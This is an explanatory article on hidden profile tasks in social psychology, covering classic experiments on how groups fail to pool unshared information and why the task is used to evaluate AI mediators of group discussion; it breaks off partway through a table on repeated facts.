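# Hidden profile tasks as a test of AI mediators

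## What is a hidden profile task, and how reliably do groups fail it?

A hidden profile task is a group decision in which members can identify the best option only by pooling what they know. Typically, three to six people choose among two or three options, such as job candidates, after each has read a different sheet of facts about them. The sheets are accurate, but each leaves out facts in a way that makes an inferior option look good, so a group that merely combines its members' first impressions will usually choose wrongly. Social psychologists have used the task since the mid-1980s to study how groups fail to use what their members know. Since the arrival of large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), researchers have also used it to test whether AI can help groups make better decisions.

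### A worked example

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) describes a small hidden profile task with two candidates and three judges. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while Candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses. If every fact counts equally, A is the better choice.

The task depends on which judges get which facts. All three judges learn A's three weaknesses and B's three strengths. A's six strengths are split among the judges, two each, and so are B's six weaknesses. In the table below, each number in the first four rows stands for one fact, so "1, 2" and "3, 4" are different strengths of the same candidate.

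| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's strengths | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | six |
| A's weaknesses | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | three |
| B's strengths | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | three |
| B's weaknesses | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | six |
| A's score (strengths minus weaknesses) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| B's score (strengths minus weaknesses) | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |

Each judge sees two strengths and three weaknesses for A, and three strengths and two weaknesses for B. All three therefore prefer B before the discussion, and a vote at that point would unanimously pick the wrong option. Averaging their opinions would not help, because they all err in the same direction.

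In principle, sharing a few facts could change the judges' minds. Every judge starts with B two points ahead. Each new fact from a colleague is either a strength of A or a weakness of B, so it moves the score one point towards A. A judge who hears three of the eight facts that the other two hold, and gives them full weight, should switch to A. More facts are needed if the group counts only those said aloud. Once the six facts everyone knows have been mentioned, B leads by six points, so the judges must mention seven of the other twelve to put A ahead.

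In this example, six of the eighteen facts are shared information, meaning that every group member has them before discussion. The other twelve are unshared information, meaning that only one member has each fact; some researchers call this private or unique information. Some tasks also include facts that several but not all members have. Option B is the decoy, the inferior option that looks best to members based on their own information.

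A hidden profile is strong if every member's own information favours the decoy, as it does here, and weak if members start with differing preferences. With three candidates, for instance, an experimenter can write the sheets so that half the group initially favours B and the other half C, while the best candidate is A.

The three judges may have picked B because they never pooled their facts, or because they pooled everything and cared more about B's three strengths than the experimenter had expected. To tell these apart, researchers run a full-information condition, a control in which every member gets all the facts. This gives the solution rate (the share of groups that choose the best option) for groups that had nothing to pool. If that rate is high and the rate with divided facts is low, dividing the facts caused the difference. The control also gives a realistic ceiling for the solution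 rate, which may be well below 100%.

### The original experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used a mock student election that set the pattern for later work. Students at Miami University met in groups of four, as a political caucus, and chose the best of three hypothetical candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile contained 16 facts, such as grade point average and views on dormitory visiting hours. Stasser and Titus sorted the facts into positive, neutral and negative, using ratings that a separate sample had given such facts beforehand. Candidate A had eight positive facts, four neutral and four negative. Candidates B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative.

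In the full-information condition, every member read all 48 facts. In the other two conditions, each member read ten facts about each candidate, eight shared and two unshared, so a group of four still had the complete profiles between them. One of these conditions matches what researchers now call a strong hidden profile. Every member saw only two of A's eight positive facts but all four negative ones, and saw all four of B's positive facts but only one of B's negative ones. In the other condition, which matches a weak profile, the facts about A were distributed the same way, but two members' sheets favoured B and the other two members' sheets favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to help because they thought a divided group would examine the evidence more thoroughly.

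The instructions in all conditions warned participants that their descriptions might be incomplete and that other members might have information they didn't. After reading, participants privately recorded a preference. The experimenters then collected the sheets, participants wrote down what they could remember, and the groups discussed and decided.

| Condition | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A | Number of groups |
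|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 67% | 85% | 83% | 18 |
| Strong profile | 25% | 20% | 24% | 21 |
| Weak profile | 21% | 17% | 12% | 17 |

Dividing the facts among group members cut the solution rate from 83% to 18% across the two hidden profile conditions. Random guessing among the three candidates would have produced 33%. Disagreement did not bring the hoped-for benefit. Groups with a weak profile did somewhat worse than groups with a strong one, but the difference was two successful groups against five and could easily be chance.

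The two columns of individual preferences show that discussion drew members towards the best candidate when they had full information, and slightly away when the facts were divided among them. Under the strong profile, support for the decoy rose from 61% to 75%. Stasser and Titus also found that 52 of the 56 groups chose a candidate who had started with the most supporters or tied for the most. All seven groups that found A without full information contained at least two members who had favoured A from the outset. So these data give little sign that any group discovered the hidden profile by talking.

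A quarter of the members under the strong profile preferred A before discussion began, even though their sheets were written to make A unappealing. Three of the 18 groups with full information chose someone other than A. Students evidently differed over what makes a good president, and some of the "failure" in the experiment is simply difference of opinion.

### How large is the failure across studies?

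The most cited estimate comes from a 2012 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which covered 65 studies from 25 years of research. Its main finding was that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to solve the task than groups with full information. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) is among the papers that repeat this finding.

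"Eight times less likely" can refer to probabilities or to odds. In everyday use, it refers to probabilities: if groups with full information succeed 80% of the time, groups with a hidden profile succeed 10% of the time. But researchers who pool pass-or-fail results usually work with odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and dividing those odds by eight gives 1 to 2, or a success rate of 33%. A reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities will think the average group does far worse on hidden profile tasks than it does.

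The odds reading is much more plausible. On the everyday reading, the typical solution rate for a hidden profile could not exceed 12.5% even if groups with full information never made a mistake, and many experiments have found higher rates. In Sharika and colleagues' own experiment, 23 of the 44 groups they analysed, or 52%, reached the correct consensus. The profile was a strong one, since each member's own information favoured a wrong candidate. But the procedure may have helped the groups, because the instructions told participants to count every attribute equally and said that exactly one candidate was the most suitable, and members could take written notes into a discussion of up to 15 minutes.

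By the same measure, dividing the facts hurt groups unusually badly in the 1985 experiment. The odds of success were 15 to 3 for groups with full information and 7 to 31 for groups with divided facts, an odds ratio of about 22. The ratio of probabilities is only 4.5. The two ratios also differ in research on AI. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.69 for groups with an AI facilitator, but those groups were about 1.7 times as likely to succeed as groups without one (56.5% against 32.6%).

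Lu, Yuan and McLeod also asked what distinguishes groups that choose well. According to Nicholson and colleagues' summary, the meta-analysis found that decision quality had a correlation of .56 with the proportion of unshared facts that members mentioned at least once, a form of coverage. Its correlation with discussion focus, meaning how far members concentrated their talk on unshared facts, was .25. Squaring these correlations gives a rough estimate that coverage is associated with 31% of the variation in decision quality and focus with 6%. Mentioning a fact once seems to matter a good deal more than dwelling on it. However, attentive groups may both share more and reason better, so these correlations do not show how much forcing an increase in coverage would improve decisions.

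Later syntheses have been narrower. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* pools nine studies by its own authors and examines gender and individuals' decisions. It does not give a new estimate of how often groups fail, and the 2012 figures are still the ones usually cited.

### Paying groups to get it right

The classic result is open to doubt because the students had nothing at stake and the "best" candidate depended on their taste in student politicians. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, addressed both problems by giving all group members identical preferences and paying them for good choices.

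They kept the structure of the 1985 task, including groups of four and three candidates with 16 characteristics each. But the sheets gave only a rating for each characteristic, not a description that a student might like or dislike. Each positive rating on the chosen candidate was worth $1.00, each neutral rating was worth nothing, and each negative rating cost 50 cents. Under a strong profile, the best candidate was worth $6.00 and the decoy $2.00. From a single member's sheet, the best candidate appeared to be worth nothing and the decoy $3.50.

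Paying participants produced the intended preferences before discussion. In the strong-profile rounds, 43 of 48 individual choices (90%) went to the decoy, compared with 61% in Stasser and Titus's study. Members studied their sheets for three minutes, handed them in, and then met for five minutes with a blank checklist and the payment formula in front of them. The payment did not help the groups find the best candidate, whom only 2 of 18 chose.

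In two further rounds, Lightle and colleagues let members bring their sheets into the discussion, and all 12 groups chose correctly. The same 24 students took part in every round, and the rounds with sheets always came last because the reverse order might have revealed the trick. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not much, since success did not rise steadily in a second experiment that ran for five rounds without sheets.

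That second experiment tested whether groups failed because participants had too much to remember. In the first experiment, members had correctly recalled about a third of what they read, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed to recall 58% for their group to have a better than even chance of success. So the researchers cut each candidate to seven characteristics and showed each member four of them. Correct recall rose to 85%. If members had shared everything they remembered and made no errors, groups should have solved about 78% of the tasks. They solved 14 of 40, or 35%, which is no better than guessing.

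These groups worked carefully. They filled in 60% of the checklists completely, and 93% of the time they chose a candidate with the highest, or joint highest, payment on their own checklist. Their discussions also helped, since only 5% of individual members had preferred the best candidate beforehand. The problem was errors in the checklist entries. When someone misremembers a shared fact, the others can correct it, but nobody else can correct a mistake about an unshared one. On this account, much of the failure comes from the structure of the task combined with fallible memory, and less from unwillingness to share.

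The jump from 2 in 18 to 12 in 12 suggests that comparing solution rates between studies can be misleading, because whether members can look at their facts during the discussion may matter more than anything a facilitator does. Lightle and colleagues knew of earlier experiments that had allowed access to the sheets, but of none in which every group succeeded, so the simple numerical ratings and the payments probably helped as well. A version of the task that every group solves is useless for testing a facilitator, because the solution rate can't improve.

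### AI mediators and why their evaluators use the task

An AI mediator is an AI system that takes part in a group's discussion to improve it. It may run the conversation, join as a team member with its own facts or views, or carry information between people.

An AI mediator can intervene in a group's process or in the content of its discussion, a distinction that *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) takes from the practice of human facilitators. A process intervention helps with how the group talks, such as by keeping time, inviting quiet members to speak or summarising what people have said, without adding any judgement about the decision itself. A content intervention adds facts, arguments or a recommendation. In the worked example with three judges, asking Judge 2 to list everything on the sheet about candidate A would be a process intervention. Announcing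 two more strengths of A, or recommending A, would be a content intervention.

A mediator that has all the sheets can solve the task alone by counting. If the group then follows its advice, the experiment has shown that people will listen to a well-informed adviser. If the mediator has no facts about the options and the group's choices still improve, the improvement must have come from something the members did with their own knowledge. This is why Alsobay and colleagues and Córdova and colleagues both withheld the options' attributes from their AI facilitators.

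The line between guiding the process and contributing content can blur in practice. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the AI facilitator sometimes played devil's advocate, suggesting an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. The researchers count this as work on the process because the AI did not know which candidate was correct. But a message that argues for a particular candidate comes close to what Alsobay and colleagues would call content, even if the sender doesn't know the correct choice. A summary can also bias a discussion if it leaves out one member's point.

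Hidden profile tasks are useful to evaluators because they have a known correct answer and a record of who knew what, both of which real decisions lack. A company that hires one applicant never learns how the others would have done, and investigators usually reconstruct who held which piece of information only after a disaster, if at all. Córdova and colleagues give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which separate American agencies each held clues to the plot but none put them all together. Without a known correct answer, an evaluator of an AI mediator has to rely on whether people talked more, agreed more or liked the experience, and a group can do all of these and still make the wrong choice.

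In a hidden profile task, the experimenter writes every fact and gives it to a particular person. Alsobay and colleagues, for example, had groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. If each good fact counts as plus one and each bad fact as minus one, Eldoron scores 6 and Myloria scores 2, but the facts on each member's own sheet make Myloria look better. A researcher can check the transcript to see whether the person who held each fact mentioned it. Córdova and colleagues did this by hand for 3,655 messages, coding which candidate and which attribute each one discussed. Such checks make it easier to tell whether a group chose wrongly because members never mentioned the decisive facts or despite hearing them, two failures that call for different help from a mediator.

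Experimenters can also adjust the difficulty by changing the number of facts or the strength of the profile, and can produce several versions of one problem. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) describes two versions with the same structure and difficulty, which allowed a fair comparison between people leading AI teammates and people leading human ones.

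Stasser and Titus called an option best only in the sense that most of the information available to the group supports it. They explicitly did not claim that it was correct, and noted that no accepted standard of correctness exists for a choice between student politicians. A mediator that raises the solution rate has therefore helped a group act on the balance of its own evidence, under a scoring rule that the experimenter chose.

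## Why do facts known to one member go unmentioned?

In the example with three judges, each judge needed to hear only three of the other judges' unshared facts to change their mind. Groups often fail to exchange even that many, partly because only one person can bring up each unshared fact, and that person has to remember it and decide to mention it. When four people know a fact, any of them can bring it up.

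### The sampling model

Stasser and Titus built their 1985 experiment around this idea, which they called the biased sampling model. They assumed that members rarely say everything they know and instead contribute a sample of it. Cruz (1994), in *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*, sets the model out as a formula. Suppose that everyone who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, whatever the others do. Each holder then stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all n holders stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the fact comes up at all is therefore

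1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each member of a group of four independently mentions a fact they know with probability p = 0.3. All four stay silent about a shared fact with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so it is mentioned with probability 0.76. An unshared fact has only one holder, so it is mentioned with probability 0.30. This gap arises even if nobody hides facts or prefers to discuss familiar ones. In a group of eight, the probability rises to 0.94 for a shared fact but stays at 0.30 for an unshared one.

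Whether this gap misleads the group depends on how many facts of each kind there are. The three judges have six shared facts, which all favour the decoy B, and twelve unshared facts, which all favour A. On average, they will mention more facts favouring A than B only if 12p is greater than 6 × [1 − (1 − p)^3], which requires p to be above 0.38. If p is 0.3, they will mention about 3.9 shared facts and 3.6 unshared ones on average, which slightly favours B.

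Lightle and colleagues used the same reasoning to calculate their 58% recall threshold. They assumed that members recall each fact with probability p and say everything they recall. Under their strong profile and payment rule, the best candidate then looks better than the decoy if 10p is greater than 6 × [1 − (1 − p)^4]. At the actual recall rate of 33%, the decoy would look about $1.50 better on the average checklist, even if members shared everything they recalled.

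The formula implies that an AI mediator that simply asks everyone to share more can help shared facts more than unshared ones. In a group of four, if the request raises p from 0.2 to 0.3, the chance of hearing an unshared fact rises by 10 percentage points, but the chance of hearing a shared one rises by 17, from 0.59 to 0.76. A small general increase helps unshared facts more only when p is already above about 0.37. So a mediator in a quiet group would do better to ask for facts that nobody has mentioned yet, or to ask each member in turn what else their sheet contained.

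### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats members' decisions to mention a fact as independent, but members tend to remember and forget the same facts, so extra holders add less than the formula implies. Suppose that each member mentions half the facts with probability 0.6 and never mentions the other half. The average chance that an unshared fact is mentioned is still 0.3, but the average chance for a shared fact falls from 0.76 to 0.49.

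During the discussion, one member's remark can also remind another of a related fact, or take up the time in which that person would have spoken. In pooled results from 20 publications, groups discussed more shared than unshared information, but by a smaller margin than researchers had expected.

The value of p also depends on which option a fact supports. In their original model, Stasser and Titus expected members to remember facts more easily when they fit their current preference, and to follow what they called a norm of advocacy, a social expectation that people will argue for the option they prefer. In a hidden profile, both biases make members less likely to mention the facts that only they know, because those facts count against their first choice.

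Memory seems to explain only a small part of this bias. In Lightle and colleagues' second experiment, participants correctly recalled 76% of the negative facts about the candidate they preferred, compared with 85% of all facts. The researchers estimated that removing this difference would have raised the solution rate from 35% to at most 40.5%. Separately, members who are advocating for an option may remember a fact against it but see no reason to mention it. A mediator can address this by asking for each option's strengths and weaknesses before asking anyone which option they favour.

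### Why unshared facts come up late

The basic formula gives the chance that a fact comes up, but not when. *Modeling the entry of shared and unshared information into group discussion* (Larson, 1997) reviews a dynamic version of the model and provides a computer program for running it. In this version, shared facts tend to come up first because more members can mention them. As the group works through them, unshared facts make up a growing proportion of those still unmentioned.

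A simplified calculation for the three judges shows how this works. All three judges know each of the six shared facts, which makes 18 opportunities to mention one. The twelve unshared facts provide only 12. If every opportunity is equally likely to produce the next new fact, the first fact has a 60% chance of being shared, although only a third of the facts are. Once someone mentions a shared fact, all three opportunities to introduce it disappear. The table gives the average result if the discussion continues in this way.

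| New facts mentioned so far | Shared | Unshared | Ahead on the facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | B |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | B |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about level |
| 12 | 5.4 | 6.6 | A |
| 18 | 6 | 12 | A |

If the judges stop after six facts, they will probably have heard more evidence for the decoy. The balance changes only after about nine facts, and they may already have agreed by then.

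In real discussions, shared facts do tend to come up before unshared ones. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys (1994), in *Information sharing in decision-making groups*, asked groups of three to choose a teacher for an introductory psychology course. Untrained groups focused first on shared information and later on unshared information. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, found that shared facts also came up earlier when teams of three physicians diagnosed two hypothetical patients, despite the physicians' experience with real cases.

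The evidence that longer discussions lead to better decisions is weaker. Cruz expected accurate decisions to be more common in longer discussions but did not find this. In the pooled results, the bias towards shared information was smaller in experiments that gave groups less than 30 minutes. Neither finding is conclusive. Groups can stop early because they have found the answer or talk for a long time because they are confused, and experiments with different time limits usually differ in other ways too. Still, extra time helps only if members use it to introduce new facts.

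A mediator's practical task is to delay the decision while new facts are still coming out. An AI facilitator that hurries the group towards a vote to keep time could do harm. Training may change the usual order. In the experiment on choosing a teacher, groups trained in group decision-making discussed more information of both kinds, and their focus did not shift over time. Making the task seem more important only slowed the rate at which facts emerged, so a mediator that stresses how much the decision matters is unlikely to help the group cover its facts any faster.

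### Group size, information load and repetition

In 1989, Stasser, Taylor and Hanna compared groups of three and six. On average, the groups mentioned 46% of their shared facts and 18% of their unshared ones. The gap was wider in the larger groups, as the model implies, but smaller overall than the model predicts. If each holder independently mentioned a fact with probability 0.18, groups of three would have mentioned about 45% of the shared facts and groups of six about 70%, for an average of 57%. The actual figure may be lower because members tend to remember the same facts or crowd one another out.

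The researchers also told some groups to review the information before stating preferences. These groups discussed more facts, but most of the increase was in shared ones. The formula predicts this result for a general encouragement when p is low. This is a concern for anyone designing a mediator that only prompts the group to be thorough.

The more facts members must handle (the information load), the less likely they are to remember any particular one. In a 1987 experiment, Stasser and Titus varied both the load and the percentage of facts that were shared. Discussion spread unshared facts effectively only when members had few facts and most were unshared. A mediator can reduce the load by having members discuss one option or one attribute at a time, or by letting them keep their notes.

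Cruz varied group size and the percentage of shared facts in an experiment with 600 students in groups of four and eight. Groups of four with 38% shared information made more accurate decisions than groups of eight or groups with 67% shared information. Having fewer shared facts may have left more of the discussion for unshared ones. It also gave members less reason to favour the decoy at the start, so the better decisions don't necessarily mean that members mentioned more unshared facts.

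Even in the most successful of these conditions, discussion spread few facts. In the groups of four with 38% shared information, members recalled an average of 1.7 of the best candidate's eight strengths before discussion and 2.9 afterwards. Members who had read all the facts recalled more than five before discussion.

Even after a fact has been mentioned, groups also tend to repeat it less often if it was unshared than if it was shared. Memory explains part of this. People remember facts they hear from others in a discussion better if they had already read them, and they remember best what they said themselves. An unshared fact is new to everybody except its holder, so fewer people can easily bring it up again.

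Some repetition is useful, however. Lightle and colleagues found 141 errors in what members had written down about shared facts before the discussion, and the groups corrected 124 of them on their checklists. Clearing up such disagreements takes time, which may be one reason groups talk so much about what everyone knows. A mediator that discouraged all repetition could leave more mistakes uncorrected. It could instead keep a written list with one entry for each fact, so that a fact mentioned once remains as visible as one mentioned five times. The group could not tell from the list whether the only member who knew a fact had misremembered it.

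### Looking competent

Members can also get less social reward for mentioning unshared facts. In *Mutual Enhancement*, Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman reported three experiments on how people judge one another while exchanging information. They found that members evaluate each other more positively when they mention shared information, and they called this effect mutual enhancement. In the second experiment, the effect was not related to how much participants liked their partners or how similar they thought their opinions were.

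*A social validation explanation for mutual enhancement* (Wittenbaum and Bowman, 2004) proposed and tested the idea that people take a familiar fact as confirmation. If a colleague mentions something that I also read, I can see that the colleague is accurate, and the remark suggests that my own information is accurate and relevant too. I can't check a colleague's fact this way if I have never seen it.

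Mojzisch, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2014) argue instead, in *The Consistency Principle in Interpersonal Communication*, that members think more highly of someone whose information confirms their preferences than of someone whose information contradicts them. In a hidden profile, a member who brings up shared facts is usually also supporting the option the others favour, so an ordinary discussion can't show whether the others approve because they already knew the facts or because the facts support their preference.

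A mediator's best approach depends on why members hold facts back. If they hold back a fact because the others haven't heard it before, the mediator can explain at the start that members have different information, and can show that a new fact is useful by asking a follow-up question about it. If they hold it back because it contradicts the group's favourite option, the mediator has to make it acceptable to speak against the favourite, while facts that support it need no help. The mediator might ask every member for one weakness of the favourite, so that nobody has to volunteer criticism. Under either account, simply asking members to share leaves the social risk in place, though answering a direct question may feel less risky than interrupting a group that agrees.

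### Status and reluctance to speak

Mentioning unshared information is socially riskier for some members than for others. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* (Wittenbaum and Park, 2001) concludes that members whom others already regard as capable, such as leaders, experts and people of high status, discuss unshared information more than other members do. They don't need to improve their image by mentioning facts that everyone recognises, whereas a junior member does and may therefore hold back the one fact the group lacks.

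Reluctance to speak becomes a bigger problem as groups grow. Cruz points out that the probability that a group includes someone with a given trait follows the same formula as the probability that someone mentions a shared fact. If one person in ten is too anxious to speak up, a group of four has a 34% chance of including such a person, and a group of eight has a 57% chance. Adding members therefore makes a shared fact more likely to come up, but also raises the chance that someone will keep an unshared fact to themselves.

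Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz (1998), in *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information*, compared participative leaders with directive ones. Groups brought up more facts under participative leaders, but this was true of shared facts as well as unshared ones. So inviting participation does not by itself correct the imbalance between shared and unshared facts.

An AI mediator would have to notice who has not contributed and ask that person something specific, such as what they read about a candidate's experience. A request to the whole group is likely to bring more talk from people already comfortable talking. Even a direct question may fail if the member fears how a superior will react. In that case the mediator would need to offer a private channel, which raises the separate issue of an AI speaking on a member's behalf.

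### Withholding on purpose

In the studies described so far, members had no reason to want the group to choose badly. Toma and Butera (2009) gave some members such a reason by having them compete, while others cooperated, in groups of three. Competition led members to withhold unshared information, but the difference for shared information was not statistically significant. This makes strategic sense, since hiding a fact that the others already know achieves little. Competing members were also more reluctant to abandon their initial preferences, and their groups made worse decisions.

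In experiments that Steinel, Utz and Koning published in 2010, participants with selfish motives concealed important private information or lied about it, while participants with cooperative motives tended to reveal it honestly. The other members of a group cannot check such a lie, just as they cannot check an honest mistake.

Asking members to share will not help when someone remembers a fact, knows that it matters and has decided to withhold it. Reminders, more time and a friendlier atmosphere do not make withholding less attractive. The group would have to change what members gain from the outcome or get the information elsewhere. Success only in groups whose members all had the same payments at stake, as in Lightle and colleagues' experiments, would not show that a mediator could deal with rivals.

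One safeguard is to give each important fact to more than one person. Lightle and colleagues recommend that organisations duplicate some information in this way, mainly so that members can catch one another's mistakes. If each holder independently mentions a fact with probability p = 0.3, adding a second holder raises the chance that the group hears it from 0.30 to 0.51. If the two holders have opposing interests, one may also have a reason to reveal what the other would hide. But somebody has to arrange this before the meeting, while people are gathering information, so a mediator that joins only for the discussion cannot do it.

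## Why do groups choose wrongly after the facts are out?

Even if the three judges overcome all these obstacles and hear all eighteen facts, they may not switch from B to A, although a simple count favors A. When psychologists have given people the complete facts after they had formed a preference, many have kept their original choice.

### Full disclosure without a discussion

In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) had participants do the task alone. Each participant read an incomplete set of facts about a hiring decision and stated a preference. Participants then read what looked like the transcript of a three-person discussion, in which the speakers mentioned every fact but reached no decision. Finally, they rated how important and accurate each fact was and how strongly it counted for or against the candidate,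 and they chose again.

Most participants whose first set of facts was misleading failed to pick the best candidate. Poor sharing could not explain the failure, because the transcript contained every fact, and neither could premature agreement, because participants had no group to bargain with or give in to. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found that participants rated facts that supported their first choice more highly than facts that contradicted it, and that this difference statistically accounted for their tendency to keep that choice. Researchers call this tendency the individual preference effect.

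The effect can occur without deliberate distortion. People look more closely at a fact that contradicts their opinion and tend to find weaknesses in it, while they accept a fact that fits without much checking.

The transcript still resembled a group discussion in that the speakers confirmed one another's shared facts and readers had to pick the facts out of ordinary conversation. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues used plain lists instead in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (2010). Participants chose among three candidates for a professorship, with 45 facts spread over three lists.

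| What participants did | Choosing the best candidate | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Read one complete list, then chose | 87% | 15 people |
| Read all three lists together, then chose | 78% | 18 people |
| Chose from one list, read the other two, then chose again | 25% | 16 people |
| Chose from one list each, then decided as a group | 7% | 15 groups |

Having to choose a candidate from the first list cut the success rate from 78% to 25%, although people in both conditions ended up with the same three lists. They could study the lists for as long as they needed, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

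The lists also suggest how heavily people discounted the new facts. On the first list, the decoy was four points ahead of the best candidate, counting strengths minus weaknesses. The other two lists added six strengths of the best candidate and four weaknesses of the decoy. Someone who added up the points would still prefer the decoy only if they gave each new fact less than 40% of the weight of an old one.

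Faulmüller and colleagues then calculated how often groups of three such people would choose correctly if they shared everything. Under majority rule, at least two of the three must be right, which has a probability of 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 16%. If one member who sees the answer can always convince the others, the probability is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. The researchers concluded that almost half of groups would fail even under this ideal rule. The estimate is rough because the 25% individual success rate comes from 4 of 16 people. The true individual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%, which would put the group rate under the ideal rule between 20% and 89%.

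Even so, an AI mediator could get every fact into the conversation without changing most members' minds. An evaluator therefore needs to measure conversion (how often a group chooses the best option once the facts its members have mentioned support that option) separately from coverage.

### Facts that others can confirm, and facts one already had

People also give more credit to a fact when someone else can confirm it, and no one else can confirm an unshared fact. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, distinguish this effect, called social validation, from an ownership bias, in which people consider their own information more valid than what others tell them. Shared facts benefit from both effects because every member already had them and can confirm them.

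The effect of corroboration seems to be separate from the effect of already knowing a fact. In an experiment that Brodbeck and colleagues describe, participants thought more highly of facts that other members could corroborate, whether they themselves had known those facts beforehand or first heard them from someone else.

Trusting a confirmed fact is often sensible because people misremember, as they did in Lightle and colleagues' experiments. In a hidden profile, however, the decisive facts are the ones no other member can confirm. A mediator could ask the member who mentions such a fact to show its source, since a document can partly substitute for another member's confirmation.

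Faulmüller and colleagues tested whether people need this kind of confirmation to stick with a wrong choice. They returned to the transcript method and gave some participants a sheet that favoured candidate C. In the transcript, the facts that the speakers confirmed favoured B, while the complete facts favoured A. After reading it, 58% of these participants stayed with C, 23% chose A and 19% chose B. Other participants had a sheet that favoured B, so the confirmed facts supported their first choice, and 58% of them also kept it.

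People can keep a preference without anyone confirming the facts behind it. It is harder to rule out that they favor information they regard as their own. In the experiment with lists, the people who chose early had a first list headed "Your information", while those who saw all three lists together were told that the lists came from colleagues. Some of the difference between 25% and 78% may come from that label.

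### Bargaining over opinions

A group can also mention facts without using them, because its members focus on combining their opinions. Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, asked groups of three to judge students' course grades from short descriptions. Members made their own estimates first and then agreed on one. Facts that all three had read influenced the group's estimate more than facts that only one had read. But once Gigone and Hastie accounted for the members' individual estimates, the number of members who had known a fact no longer mattered. The facts seem to have affected the group through the opinions members had already formed, with little further effect from the discussion.

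Simple averaging would produce this pattern. Suppose anyone who reads about a student's good attendance raises their estimate by 0.3 grade points. The group's average rises by 0.3 if all three members have read it, but by only 0.1 if one has. If that member mentions the attendance aloud, the average stays the same unless the other two revise their estimates. The groups' estimates were in fact no more accurate than the average of their members' estimates.

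The procedure encouraged haste. According to Brodbeck and colleagues, the groups averaged 36 decisions in 56 minutes, or about one every 90 seconds. Groups with a single important decision may behave differently. Brodbeck and colleagues also cite a study in which about a third of juries voted early and frequently, another third reviewed the evidence before settling on a verdict, and the rest had no clear style.

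Combining opinions works well when members have independent evidence. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021), each member of a three-person group saw a different rapid sequence of red and blue discs, and the group had to decide whether a fair or a biased coin had produced the colours. After discussion, the seven groups were as accurate as a statistical rule that gives more weight to confident votes, and more accurate than a simple majority vote. An AI mediator that weights members' votes by confidence could therefore do well on the disc task but fail completely on a strong hidden profile, where every vote goes to the decoy.

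### Hearing what the others prefer

According to Andreas Mojzisch, a psychologist who studies hidden profile tasks, 90% of group discussions begin with members sharing their preferences (Jarrett, 2010, *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*). Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found in four experiments that this habit harms group decisions (*Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*).

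In the first three experiments, participants read their own facts, and some then received made-up reports of what the other members preferred. All of them then read the other members' facts. Participants who had not seen the reports were more likely to find the best candidate. The researchers attributed this to attention, since participants who had seen the reports paid less attention to the facts that followed. They ruled out the explanations that these participants were bolstering their own position or had more to take in. Seeing the reports made participants less likely to find the best candidate even when one of the other members supposedly favoured that candidate. A final experiment, in which 60 groups of three talked face to face, gave the same result.

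The harm may depend on whether the other group members agree with the person judging the facts. In *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) had participants choose between two job candidates who looked about equally good on the first sheet. The researchers told some participants that most of their group agreed with them, and told the rest that all three colleagues preferred the other candidate. Each participant then read three more sheets, whose new facts mostly favoured the candidate they had rejected.

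Only 22% of people who believed they were in the majority switched to the better candidate, compared with 56% of those who believed they were in the minority and 53% of those who heard nothing about the others' preferences. People who thought they were in the majority judged new facts more favourably when those facts supported their choice, which explained part of the gap. Those who thought they were in the minority may have done well partly because they deferred to colleagues who they believed preferred the better candidate.

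Members of a group with a strong hidden profile are like the people who switched least often, because everyone they ask agrees with them. If a mediator opened with a straw poll, the group would learn that everyone favors the decoy before anyone had shared a fact. Telling the group midway that it seems to be reaching agreement could have a similar effect.

### Facts that people hear more than once

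Fiedler and colleagues tested whether repetition alone could mislead people who had all the facts and no earlier preference to defend. In three experiments, participants listened to recorded descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. The recordings repeated some facts in slightly different words. D was the best applicant on the facts, but the repetitions made B sound best. The table shows the design and the average ratings, out of 100, from the first experiment.

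| Applicant | Different facts (good/bad) | Facts as heard (good/bad) | Rating without repeats | Rating with repeats | Rating with repeats and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
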